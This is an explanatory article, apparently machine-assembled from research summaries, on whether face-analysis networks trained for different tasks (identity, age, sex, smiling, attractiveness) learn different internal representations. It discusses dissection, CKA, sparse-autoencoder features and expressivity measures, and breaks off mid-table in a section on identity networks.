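# Task dependence of learned features in face models: do networks trained for different purposes represent the same faces differently?

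## What does it mean for two face models to have different internal representations?

A face model is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs something about it, such as whose face it is, how old the person looks, or whether they are smiling. What a network learns to output is its task. Developers build face models for many tasks, often from similar designs and similar photographs. The question of task dependence is whether a network for estimating age and a network for recognising people represent the same face differently internally, and whether the task is the reason. "Differently" can mean at least four things here, and two networks can differ in one sense but not in another.

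### From photograph to output

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. These pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the last layer gives the output. A unit is one channel or neuron in a layer, with its own response to each image, and a layer may have hundreds of them. The weights, which are adjustable numbers inside each layer, determine what a unit responds to. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them gradually to reduce a loss function, also called the objective, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.

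Face networks learn their features rather than being given them by hand. The early layers learn to respond to simple patterns, the middle layers to facial features such as eyes and noses, and the last layers to whole faces, according to *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2023), a survey of methods for looking inside these models.

A layer's representation of a set of images is the pattern of all its units' responses to them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write this pattern as a table with one row per image and one column per unit, so a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units give a table of 1,000 by 512. Every comparison below starts from two such tables made from the same photographs.

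The task fixes the form of the output, and it also fixes what someone has to know about each training photograph.

| Task | Output | Label each photograph needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name from a fixed list, or an embedding | Who the person is, with several photographs per person |
| Age | A number of years or an age band | The person's age, from records or a guess |
| Sex | One of two classes | Sex, from records or a judgement |
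| Expression | One of a few classes, such as happiness or anger | A judgement of the expression |
| Head pose | The rotation of the head in three dimensions | Angles from a measurement or a fitted 3D model |
| Attractiveness | A score, or a yes or no | Ratings from a group of people |

Some of these labels depend much more on judgement than others. A name is a fact about the person, whereas an expression label is a judgement and an attractiveness label records the rater's taste. John and colleagues point out that a smile need not mean joy and that wrinkles do not map directly onto age.

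Changing the task usually changes the objective too. In *FaceXFormer*, Narayan, VS and colleagues (2024) built a single network for nine facial tasks (not including identity or attractiveness) and still used different losses for different tasks. They used cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct class, for sex and expression. They used the average of cross-entropy and absolute error for age, and a geodesic loss, which measures the distance between rotations, for head pose.

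Identity recognition differs from the other tasks because the system has to work on people who never appeared in its training data, so it can't rely on a fixed list of names. Instead, the network outputs a vector called an embedding for each photograph, and software compares two embeddings to decide whether the photographs show the same person. In *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), the embedding $f(x)$ of an image $x$ has 128 numbers and a length of 1, so the squared distance between two faces' embeddings runs from 0 to 4. The system declares a match if the squared distance falls below a chosen threshold.

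There are two ways to get such an embedding. The older one trains the network to pick the right name from a list of known people, then throws the list away and keeps an intermediate layer. Schroff and colleagues train the distances directly, on triplets: an anchor photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person, and a photograph $n$ of someone else. Their triplet loss is

$$L = \sum \left[\, \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha \,\right]_+$$

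where the brackets turn negative values into zero and $\alpha$ is a margin (0.2 in their training). A triplet stops contributing once the stranger is farther from the anchor than the matching photograph by at least $\alpha$. So identity is one task with two objectives, and a difference between two recognition networks may come from the objective alone.

### Four senses of "different"

**Concepts in single units.** One network might have a unit for beards where another has none. Researchers can check this by labelling the units, a procedure called dissection. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) run the network on a large set of images in which people have marked where each concept appears. For each unit, they find the response level it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and they mark the region above that level in every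 image. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU) between the unit's regions and each concept's regions, which is the total area the two share across all images divided by the total area they cover together. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is low, so a "beard unit" may overlap with beards only loosely. The labels also depend on which concepts are listed, so a unit that responds cleanly to something missing from the list still gets a poor score. Dissecting a face model therefore requires a list of facial parts and attributes.

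**Recoverable information.** A network may encode a person's age across many units, with no single unit devoted to it. Researchers can test whether a layer carries this information by freezing the layer and training a simple classifier or regression, called a readout or probe, to predict age from its responses. A linear readout uses a weighted sum of the units' responses. If age can be predicted from one network's layer but not from the other's, the two layers differ in the information about age that can be recovered from them.

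How much a readout recovers depends on how flexible it is. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build this into the definition. They fix a target, such as age, and a family of permitted readouts. The usable information $U$ that a layer holds about the target is then

$$U = L_0 - L_1$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest loss that any readout in the family can reach without seeing the layer's responses, and $L_1$ is the lowest loss with them. Two layers can look different under linear readouts and the same under more expressive ones. "Network A encodes age and network B does not" is therefore an incomplete claim until it names the readout.

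They also prove that if two representations carry the same information about a detailed target, they carry the same information about anything that target determines. A person's identity determines their sex, as face datasets usually label it, but not their age in the photograph, expression or head pose. So two networks that match perfectly on identity must also match on sex, at least for an unlimited readout, but they need not match on the other attributes.

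**Geometry.** Here the question is which faces lie close together. Two layers might both permit a perfect readout of sex while one packs all the women into a tight cluster and the other spreads them out by age. The obvious difficulty is that unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Representational similarity analysis gets around this. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it for comparing computational models with brain recordings, where nobody knows which unit corresponds to which recording channel. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, give the procedure, which in a face network goes like this:

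1. Record the layer's responses to each photograph.
2. Compute the dissimilarity between every pair of photographs, and put the results in a table with photographs along both sides.
3. Do the same for the second network and correlate the two tables, often by rank.

By the second step, the comparison no longer involves individual units, only a list of which faces each network represents as alike. In general, the representational similarity of two networks is the extent to which their lists match.

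Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does a closely related job in one formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of responses of two layers to the same images, with each unit's average subtracted from its column. The linear version in Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

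where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top multiplies every unit in one network with every unit in the other, image by image, and adds up the squares of the totals. It looks like a comparison of units, but it equals a comparison of two image-by-image tables, $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$, whose entries measure how alike each network makes two photographs. The bottom rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

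Comparing the geometry of two networks is closely related to comparing their readouts. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks, when the readouts carry a penalty on large weights and the targets are random labellings of the images. An age readout tests one meaningful target, whereas CKA averages over targets that are mostly meaningless. CKA can therefore be high even when the networks' age readouts disagree, if age accounts for little of the overall variation in the layer.

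Information is **present** in a layer if a readout can recover it, and **used** if removing it changes the network's output. A network trained to recognize expression may contain information about sex that doesn't affect its output. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the direction in the layer that encodes sex and checking whether the expression output changes. Occlusion is a cruder intervention, made on the photograph. John and colleagues describe sliding a blank patch over the face and recording how far the network's confidence drops at each position. This locates the regions the output depends on, but it doesn't show which attribute matters, since a patch over the eyes hides evidence of age, sex and expression at once.

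### Two features, turned by 45 degrees

A toy case shows how these tests can contradict one another. Network A has a layer of two units. Unit 1 responds to age, at +1 for old and −1 for young. Unit 2 responds to sex, at +1 for women and −1 for men. Network B holds the same two features rotated by 45 degrees: its first unit computes (age − sex)/√2 and its second computes (age + sex)/√2. Four photographs give these responses:

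| Photograph | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Young man | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Old woman | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Old man | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | 0 |

Linear readouts recover age and sex equally well from both networks. In network A, the age readout uses unit 1 and ignores unit 2. In network B, it adds the two units and divides by √2, which gives +1 for both old faces and −1 for both young ones. B's sex readout subtracts unit 1 from unit 2 and also divides by √2. The readout weights have the same length in both networks, so penalizing large weights doesn't change the comparison. Harvey and colleagues note that this holds for rotations in general.

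The geometry matches too. In both networks, two faces that differ only in age or only in sex are 2 apart, and two faces that differ in both are 2.83 apart, so representational similarity analysis on these distances gives a perfect correlation. The correlation might not be perfect with the popular correlation distance, which first subtracts each photograph's average response across units, because a rotation can change that average. For CKA, $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ are both the identity matrix times 4, so each has norm √32 and the denominator is 32. The numerator is also 32, so CKA is exactly 1.

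To label the units, we count a unit as active when its response is above 0.5 and treat the whole photograph as the region. Unit 1 of network A is active only for the two old faces, so its IoU with "old" is 1. Unit 1 of network B is active only for the old man, so its IoU is one half with both "old" and "man". Unit 2 of network B similarly ties between "old" and "woman". On this evidence, network A has an age unit and a sex unit, and network B has neither. If the vocabulary had included "old man" and "old woman", B's units would have had an IoU of 1 with those labels, and the two networks would have seemed to contain entirely different concepts.

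Both verdicts are correct. The next layer can undo the rotation in its weights, so A and B can produce identical outputs for every photograph. Zhou and colleagues make this argument for real layers, and they use random rotations to test whether single units align with concepts better than arbitrary directions do. If they do, that alignment is a real property of the trained network, which dissection can detect and CKA can't. But it only describes how the network arranges its information. Showing that a network lacks age information requires a readout, because a network with few age units may still carry that information.

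Two networks can also have the same unit labels but different geometry. Let network C be network A with the age unit's responses tripled. An unpenalised linear readout still recovers both attributes perfectly, but old and young faces now lie much farther apart than women and men, and the CKA between A and C is about 0.78. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should detect this kind of stretching because the scale of a direction affects how networks learn. They also prove that a measure invariant to every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are images. Tripling both units' responses would leave CKA at 1, because CKA ignores uniform scaling.

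Even in this tiny case, finding out whether a network uses a feature takes a separate test. Suppose network A goes on to output age and network B goes on to output sex. Readouts and CKA on the layer still show no difference, yet deleting the age direction ruins A's output and doesn't affect B's. The deletion has to remove the feature's direction rather than a single unit. If B were the age network, silencing its unit 1 to remove sex would erase the age signal for the young woman and the old man.

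### What else shapes a representation

Suppose someone downloads an age network and an identity network and finds that they differ in all four senses. The task is only one candidate explanation. The others are:

- The images: who is in them, how old they are, the lighting, and how tightly someone cropped and aligned the faces. Narayan and colleagues note that landmark detection calls for aligned faces, which can remove the very variation in pose that a head pose network has to learn from.
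- The labels, meaning their errors, the habits of the people who made them, and how finely they divide the faces.
- The architecture, such as the number of layers, the units in each and the way they connect.
- The objective, which can vary within a task, as with the two routes to an embedding.
- Pretraining. Many networks start from weights that an earlier task produced, and features from that task may survive.
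- The seed, the random starting point of training. Two seeds give two networks from the same recipe, with different weights.

These factors tend to vary together, and a factor that varies with the task is a confound. For example, the expression labels in FaceXFormer's training data came from RAF-DB and AffectNet, the age and sex labels from UTKFace and FairFace, and the head pose labels from 300W-LP. Separate networks trained on those sources would differ in their training photographs as well as their tasks. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, raise the same problem for general vision models, where training objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated. The choice of test images also matters, because the same two networks can score as similar on one set of images and dissimilar on another.

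A comparison that isolates the effect of the task would use one set of photographs in which every face has both labels, such as a name and an age. It would train the same architecture on each task with several seeds, keeping the kind of starting point, the cropping and the amount of training the same. It would then compare the same layer of every network on a shared set of new photographs. The task effect would be estimated as the difference between the average similarity of networks that share a task and differ only in seed and the average similarity of networks trained on different tasks. With five seeds per task, there are 20 same-task pairs and 25 cross-task pairs. If the cross-task pairs are on average no less similar than the same-task pairs, that measure gives no evidence of a task effect, even if some individual networks differ greatly.

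Even this leaves the amount of detail in the labels uncontrolled. Identity labels sort faces into thousands of classes and sex labels into two, so a network trained on identity gets far more detailed information from the same photographs. Part of any difference between the networks could come from that detail rather than from what the labels describe. One way to check would be to train a network to tell apart two arbitrary groups of people from the dataset, which would keep the two classes of the sex task but remove their meaning.

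## What did a unit-by-unit comparison of six face models find?

In *Interpreting Face Inference Models Using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2022) compared six face models unit by unit: one each for age, sex, attractiveness and smiling, and two that they describe as face recognition models. They concluded that models trained for different tasks have different internal representations. This conclusion concerns the concepts found in single units, not geometry or what a readout could recover.

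The units of the six models matched different concepts. It is much less clear that the task caused these differences, because only two of the models shared both their training photographs and their architecture.

### Why Network Dissection struggles with faces

Teotia and colleagues started from Network Dissection, the IoU labelling method with the 0.04 cut-off. Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed it on networks that recognise objects and scenes, using images labelled for 1,197 concepts. The example units on the *Network Dissection* project page, for things like houses, dogs and trains, have IoUs between roughly 0.09 and 0.29, and these are presumably among the better ones.

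The labels still give some information about what the units respond to. When Zhou and colleagues asked people whether a label described the image patches that most strongly activated a unit, 71% of the votes for the last convolutional layer were positive, compared with 91% for labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. In their random rotation test, the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

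Faces cause two problems for this method. The first is that different properties can occupy the same pixels, as a nose and a pointy nose do. If a unit responds to every nose, its active region fits "pointy nose" in the photographs that show one about as well as it fits "nose" in general. The IoU shows where on the face the unit responds, but it may not distinguish between properties that share that location. Network Dissection then keeps only the label with the highest IoU, even if the second-highest is almost equal.

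The other problem is that some concepts have no place on the face at all. Age and sex are properties of the whole face, and for these the arithmetic rules out a label from the start. Network Dissection counts a unit as active at only 0.5% of image positions. Suppose that half of the photographs carry the label "female" over their whole area. The area that the unit and the label share is then at most 0.5% of the total, while the area they cover together is at least 50%, so the IoU can't exceed 0.01. A unit could respond to women and to nobody else and still fall short of 0.04. (The method can label whole-image scenes such as kitchens, because there are 468 scene labels and each covers only a small fraction of the images.)

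### The Face Dictionary and the three stages

One of the two parts of Teotia and colleagues' approach is the Face Dictionary, a collection of 50 facial concepts with sample photographs for each. Twelve of the concepts are global, meaning that they are subgroups of four properties of the whole face, including age, sex and skin tone. The other 38 are local, and each belongs to a region such as the eyes or the cheeks. Some of these are facial parts, like "nose", and some are attributes with a location, like "pointy nose" or "eyeglasses". The rest are action units, which are standard codes for the movements of facial muscles.

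The other part is a new procedure for assigning labels, Hierarchical Network Dissection, which has three stages.

**Stage I** handles the global concepts, one property at a time. For sex, it takes photographs of men and women and ranks them by how strongly the unit responds. Each subgroup $s$ then gets a score

$$C_s = \sum_{i \in s} r_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's response to photograph $i$ and $r_i$ is the rank of that response, with stronger responses ranking higher. Dividing by the total over all the subgroups $t$ of the property gives

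$$P_s = \frac{C_s}{\sum_t C_t}$$

$P_s$ is the share of a unit's total score that comes from subgroup $s$, though Teotia and colleagues call it a probability. A value of 0.6 for women means that photographs of women contribute 60% of the score. The unit gets the subgroup's label if the share is above 0.30 for a property with four subgroups, or above 0.55 for a property with two.

**Stage II** is close to the original Network Dissection. It computes the intersection over union (IoU) between a unit's active regions and each local concept, and uses the results to assign the unit to one region of the face.

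**Stage III** decides between the concepts within that region. It computes the same kind of rank-times-response score $C_k$ for each concept $k$, multiplies it by the IoU from Stage II, and normalises again:

$$P_k = \frac{C_k\,\mathrm{IoU}_k}{\sum_j C_j\,\mathrm{IoU}_j}$$

If the region has $K$ concepts, the average share is $1/K$. A concept becomes a label for the unit if its share is more than one and a half times the average, or $1.5/K$. Several concepts can pass this threshold, so one unit may have two or three local labels and some global ones.

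### Unit 142

For example, unit 142 in the second-to-last convolutional layer of the sex model has an IoU of 0.1914 with "5 o'clock shadow" and 0.1109 with "rosy cheeks". Network Dissection would therefore label it a 5 o'clock shadow unit. Stage III reverses the order, with a share of 0.2276 for rosy cheeks and 0.1884 for 5 o'clock shadow.

Each share is proportional to score times IoU, so dividing the share by the IoU gives the relative score, which is about 2.05 for rosy cheeks and 0.98 for 5 o'clock shadow. The reversal occurs because the unit's rank-weighted response is about 2.1 times as high for faces with rosy cheeks as for faces with 5 o'clock shadow, which outweighs the better fit of its active region to 5 o'clock shadow.

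Whether either label passes depends on $K$. The Face Dictionary lists eight entries for the cheek region, but two are "left cheek" and "right cheek", and it matters whether these count as separate concepts.

| How the cheek concepts are counted | K | Threshold, 1.5/K | Rosy cheeks (0.2276) | 5 o'clock shadow (0.1884) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right cheek both count | 8 | 0.1875 | Passes | Passes |
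| Left and right cheek count as one | 7 | 0.2143 | Passes | Fails |
| Neither counts | 6 | 0.25 | Fails | Fails |

Eight is probably the right count, since Teotia and colleagues use the unit as an example of pairing with more than one concept. If so, 5 o'clock shadow passes the threshold by 0.0009.

Under this rule, a unit can also gain labels just because the dictionary gets longer. If someone adds a ninth cheek concept to which the unit never responds, that concept's share is zero and the other shares stay the same, but the threshold drops to 0.167.

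The two labels are also hard to interpret together, because they suggest opposite sexes. The Network Dissection label, stubble, suggests that the unit helps to detect men, while the top Stage III label is rosy cheeks, which Teotia and colleagues describe as mostly present in female faces. Perhaps the unit responds to some texture or colour of the cheeks that both concepts involve and that the dictionary doesn't name. Finding out what the unit does for the sex model would require changing its response and seeing which way the output moves.

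### What the units of each model matched

| Model | Task | Training photographs | Architecture | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age in years | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | Average error of 6.6 years |
| Sex | Male or female | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | About 91% correct |
| Attractiveness | Score from 1 to 5 | SCUT-FBP5500 | ResNet-18 | Mean squared error of 0.137 |
| FaceNet | Identity | VGGFace2 | Inception-ResNet V1 | 99.6% correct |
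| FairFace | Recognition, according to the paper | FairFace | ResNet-50 | About 87% correct |
| Smile | Smiling or not | Part of CelebA | ResNet-50 | 91.2% correct |

The performance figures are not comparable. FaceNet's, for example, comes from a separate set of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Teotia and colleagues trained four of the models themselves and downloaded the attractiveness model and FaceNet. They dissected one layer near the output of each, because earlier work had found that high-level concepts mostly appear there.

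In the age model, most units favoured particular age groups, and most units with local labels also had an age label. In the sex model, the main global labels were male and female, in balanced numbers. Both results are what we would expect if the method works.

The attractiveness model was the only one with a significant number of units matched to action units, and its most common global labels concerned skin tone. Teotia and colleagues suggest that expression and skin both influence judgements of beauty. That's plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the result. The model was also the only ResNet-18 of the six and was trained on only a few thousand photographs.

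FaceNet had units that matched the vast majority of the local concepts, and it showed strong preferences within all four global properties. The FairFace model's units matched few local concepts, mostly ones that cover a large area of the face, and its global labels clustered on individual subgroups. The smile model had an unexpected number of units that favoured one sex, which Teotia and colleagues traced to an imbalance in its training photographs.

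The cheek region had the most units in every model except the attractiveness model, where the eye region had the most. Localised attributes were the most common type of local concept in every model except the attractiveness model, where action units were most common, and the FairFace model, where facial parts were.

Cheeks may be a common match more because of the method than because of the models. Teotia and colleagues acknowledge that both their method and the original tend to find concepts that take up a lot of space, and that both find very few in the nose region. IoU favors large concepts here because layers near the output have coarse response maps, which the method has to stretch to the size of the photograph, so a unit's active region is often a large blob. IoU can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If the blob is five times the size of the concept, the IoU is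 at most 0.2 even when the blob covers the concept completely.

### How much of this is due to the task?

The six models were trained on five datasets and use three architectures. Of the 15 possible pairs, only the age and sex models share both a dataset and an architecture. In every other comparison between tasks, the models also differ in their training photographs, and in some they differ in architecture too.

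The amount of training data also varied widely. FaceNet was trained on millions of photographs and IMDB-WIKI has about half a million, whereas the smile model had 6,000. SCUT-FBP5500 has 5,500, and its standard split reserves 40% of them for testing. FaceNet has units for almost every concept and the attractiveness model doesn't, which could be because of their different tasks or because FaceNet's training set was hundreds of times larger. Teotia and colleagues use dataset size as an explanation when they discuss FaceNet.

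The age and sex models are a much better comparison. They had the same architecture and trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs for two epochs (passes through the data) each, and Teotia and colleagues dissected the same layer in both. The units' labels differed in the expected direction, which is the paper's best evidence that the task affects the units.

One reason not to make too much of this difference is that the dissected layer is close to the output. A network that estimates age has to build its answer from the responses in its last layers, so at least some units there must vary with age. The same goes for sex. It would be more informative to know whether the two models differ in earlier layers, or on concepts that neither task asks for, such as glasses or expression. Teotia and colleagues did dissect earlier layers, but they reported only how many units had labels there,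 not which labels.

The other reason is that there was one training run per task. The hundreds of units in a layer all come from the same run, so they are not independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a scene-recognition network from three random starting points and found similar numbers of labelled units each time. This is weak evidence that the counts are stable, but it doesn't show how much the mix of concepts in a face model would change from one seed to the next. Teotia and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds.

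#### The two recognition models

FaceNet and the FairFace model are supposed to have the same task, yet one matched nearly every concept in the dictionary and the other matched few. If both really are recognition models, then models with the same task can differ as much as models with different tasks, which makes the paper's main conclusion look weak. Teotia and colleagues attribute the gap to the size and demographic balance of the training data. But if data can produce a gap this large between two recognition models, it could also have produced the gaps between models trained for different tasks.

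It isn't clear that the FairFace model learned to recognise people, though. Teotia and colleagues say they generated 80,000 triplets per epoch from the dataset's roughly 100,000 images. Building triplets for recognition requires knowing who is in each photograph. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, describe 108,501 images with labels for race, sex and age group, but they describe no identity labels. They detected faces in a large collection of Flickr photographs, mostly of people who aren't celebrities, and asked three workers to judge these traits for each face. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, likewise lists the dataset's task as classifying race, gender and age.

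Teotia and colleagues cite Kärkkäinen and Joo, and the number of images fits Kärkkäinen and Joo's dataset. The dataset for the *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020) has nearly the same name but does concern identity. The challenge was a competition in face verification, which means deciding whether a photograph shows the person it is supposed to show.

The paper doesn't state which labels defined a matching pair. The researchers may have treated two faces of the same race, sex or age group as a match. In that case, the network learned to group people by demographic category, which is a different task from recognition even though the triplet loss is the same. They could also have paired a photograph with an altered copy of itself, or obtained identity labels in some way they don't describe.

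The FairFace model's units had a much stronger affinity for individual subgroups than for a property as a whole. Teotia and colleagues read this as a sign of a poorer representation that generalises badly. It is also roughly what one might expect from a network trained to place members of the same demographic group close together. This is only a guess, since the pattern could have other causes, such as the smaller dataset. Until someone establishes how the triplets were made, the two models can't be used to compare networks trained on the same task or to show an effect of task.

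### How easily does a unit earn a global label?

Much of the evidence about the age and sex models consists of global labels, so it matters how easily a unit gets one. A label requires a share 0.05 above that of a unit that responds equally to every group. The threshold is 0.55 for men and women, where an equal share is 0.5, and 0.30 for four subgroups, where an equal share is 0.25.

A rough calculation shows how weak a preference can be and still pass. Suppose there are equally many photographs of men and women, and the unit's responses vary so little in size that the ranks settle the scores. Let $q$ be the chance that the unit responds more strongly to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man. The share for women is then approximately

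$$P_{\text{women}} \approx \frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.5$, the share is 0.5. A share of 0.55 requires only $q = 0.6$, so a unit can get the label "female" even though it responds more strongly to the man in four out of ten pairs. For a property with four subgroups, the same calculation gives about 0.63. Real responses vary in size, which usually pushes the shares further apart, so an even weaker preference may be enough.

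The two shares for sex add up to 1, so a unit avoids a sex label only if its share for women lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Each unit can also be labeled on any of four properties, so it's not surprising that most units get a label. For most of the models, Hierarchical Network Dissection labeled roughly 70–80% of the units in the deeper layers, compared with about 50–60% for Network Dissection. Coverage was higher for FaceNet and lowest for the FairFace and attractiveness models. Teotia and colleagues note that the two methods aren't strictly comparable, because only Hierarchical Network Dissection can assign global labels.

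They also found, to their surprise, that coverage hardly changed between the middle and late layers. They take this as a sign that the models already represent the concepts well in the middle layers. A low threshold would also explain the result, because units in any layer could pass it.

The obvious check is to dissect an untrained network. Its units will also respond more to some faces than to others, if only because the photographs differ in brightness and contrast, and this could be enough to produce at least a few skin tone labels. Zhou and colleagues also dissected an untrained network, but Teotia and colleagues report no such baseline, so we don't know how many of their global labels would also appear in an untrained network.

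The labels aren't just noise, because the method does respond to what a network has learned. When Teotia and colleagues deliberately linked glasses or greyscale photographs to one sex in the training data, the units shifted in the expected direction. The low threshold also can't by itself explain why the age and sex models have different labels, since it applies equally to both. But it does undermine any claim about how many units in a model are "age units" or "sex units", because a stricter threshold might give a much smaller number. The paper doesn't show whether the differences between models would remain with a stricter threshold. Zhou and colleagues did check this for Network Dissection and found that changing the IoU cut-off left the relative order of the networks stable.

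### From units to sparse features

A label describes what a unit responds to, but the network may do very little with that response. Researchers could already test this before the six-model comparison. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched small sets of units on and off in a network that generates pictures of scenes, which made objects appear in the pictures or vanish from them. Unit 142's IoU and share don't support a comparable conclusion about its effect on its network's output.

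More recent work has also moved away from single units. A network can hold more features than it has units if it encodes them as directions across many units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, gives this as background for using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the responses of another network. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, each representing a feature, and is trained to reconstruct each set of responses from only a few of them. The directions need not line up with any unit, so the method could find an age feature in a rotated layer where dissection would find only mixtures.

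The same caution applies to labels for sparse features. The aircraft study warns that a feature can have a coherent set of top images without influencing the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise requires explanations of a vision model to be testable by controlled experiments.

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, brought this approach to face recognition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of four recognition networks. Each embedding has 512 numbers, and the autoencoder turns it into 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active for an average face. Instead of a fixed dictionary of concepts, they use phrases. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, picks out the 1,024 photographs that best fit a phrase such as "bald person" and the 1,024 that fit it worst. Each feature $n$ then gets a selectivity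 score

$$S_n = r_n^{+} - r_n^{-}$$

where $r_n^{+}$ is the fraction of fitting photographs in which the feature is active and $r_n^{-}$ is the same fraction for the others. They take the ten features with the highest scores and look at the 10,000 photographs that activate each one most, counting each person only once. A feature keeps the label only if CLIP says that at least 80% of these photographs show the concept. This is far more demanding than a margin of 0.05.

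They then test the label by adding some of the feature's direction to a face's embedding, turning the result back into a picture with a separate decoder network, and using CLIP to measure whether the new face looks balder. At a moderate strength, the average gain in CLIP's score ranged from 0.283 to 0.527 across the four networks. The test isn't fully independent of the labelling, because both use CLIP, although with different phrases. The cosine similarity between the original embeddings and the autoencoders' reconstructions was also only about 0.77 to 0.83, so the features leave out part of what the embeddings contain.

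Todorov and colleagues moved face embeddings along each feature direction, by a distance equal to the embedding's own length, and checked whether the network still matched the face to another photograph of the same person. No direction raised the rate of missed matches by more than half a percentage point. So a recognition network's embedding can contain a feature for baldness that has little effect on the decision the network was built to make. The test was easy, since the networks missed fewer than 0.4% of matches to begin with and the threshold allowed 1% false matches. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that FaceNet relies on all of the many concepts found in it to tell people apart.

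Todorov and colleagues found a baldness feature in each of the four networks in SCOUT, which differ in architecture and cover three objectives and three training datasets. This suggests that some features appear despite these differences when the task stays the same. The evidence is weak because each network has 8,192 candidates, so a search for one good match is likely to succeed.

It also can't show whether training for recognition produces such a feature. All four networks were trained for recognition, as were the networks studied with the five earlier biometric methods that Todorov and colleagues list in their overview. One of these methods is FaceMINT, a 2025 library for analysing face recognition networks with sparse autoencoders, which still relies largely on people inspecting the top images. A network trained to estimate age from the same photographs might also have a baldness feature,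 since baldness is a clue to age.

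## What does a network trained on identity keep about age, sex and pose?

Two photographs of one person may differ in pose, lighting, expression and the person's age. When a network is trained to recognise people, the objective penalises differences between the embeddings of such photographs. One might therefore expect training on identity to remove information about everything else, and the baldness feature in SCOUT to be a rare leftover.

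Identity determines the sex label, so this expectation is wrong for sex. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *TEMPER* that, as a result, an embedding can't be independent of sex if it identifies the person with certainty.

Unlike sex, pose (the angle of the head) changes from one photograph of a person to the next. Age changes more slowly, so if a dataset's photographs of each person all come from the same few years, age is almost as fixed as sex.

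Even pose can remain in the embedding to some extent, because the triplet loss is zero for triplets that already satisfy the margin. The differences due to pose only have to stay small compared with the differences between people. We should therefore expect a network to keep information about sex and lose some, but not all, information about pose. How much it keeps about age should depend on the training photographs.

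### Expressivity in two identity networks

In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) measured, layer by layer, what two deep convolutional neural networks (DCNNs) trained on identity keep about age, sex and pose. The networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet v2, had learned from the same combination of two face datasets, without labels for any of these attributes. The test images came from IJB-C, a benchmark with 31,334 still images and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people. Another network, All-in-One, labelled the images with an age in years, a probability of being male, and the yaw (the angle of the head's turn to the left or right).

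Their measure, expressivity, is a neural-network estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing a layer's feature vector $F$ reduces uncertainty about an attribute $A$. It relies on this lower bound:

$$I(F;A) \;\ge\; \sup_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{FA}}[T_\theta] - \log \mathbb{E}_{P_F \otimes P_A}\!\left[e^{T_\theta}\right]$$

$T_\theta$ is a small network with weights $\theta$ that takes a feature vector and an attribute value and outputs a score. The first average is over true pairs, such as a photograph's features and the age of the person in it. The second is over shuffled pairs, where the age comes from a random photograph. Training adjusts the weights to make the right-hand side as large as possible, which pushes scores up for true pairs and down for shuffled ones.

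If the features carry no information about the attribute, the small network can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the bound is 0. If the attribute has two equally common values and the features determine it completely, half of the shuffled pairs will be correct by chance, so the bound reaches log 2, or about 0.69. The inequality holds for true averages, but Dhar and colleagues describe no held-out images for this step, so overfitting could make an estimate higher than the real value.

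In the final layer of both networks, expressivity was highest for age, then sex, then yaw. Identity had the lowest expressivity of the four in the early layers and rose steeply between the last pooling layer and the final one, while sex and yaw fell to their lowest values there. As a check, Dhar and colleagues also fitted a linear regression for yaw to 3,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000 others. The results for the ResNet-101 were:

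| Layer | Numbers per photograph | Yaw expressivity | Error of linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th residual block | 2,156 (a sample) | 1.36 | 11.42° |
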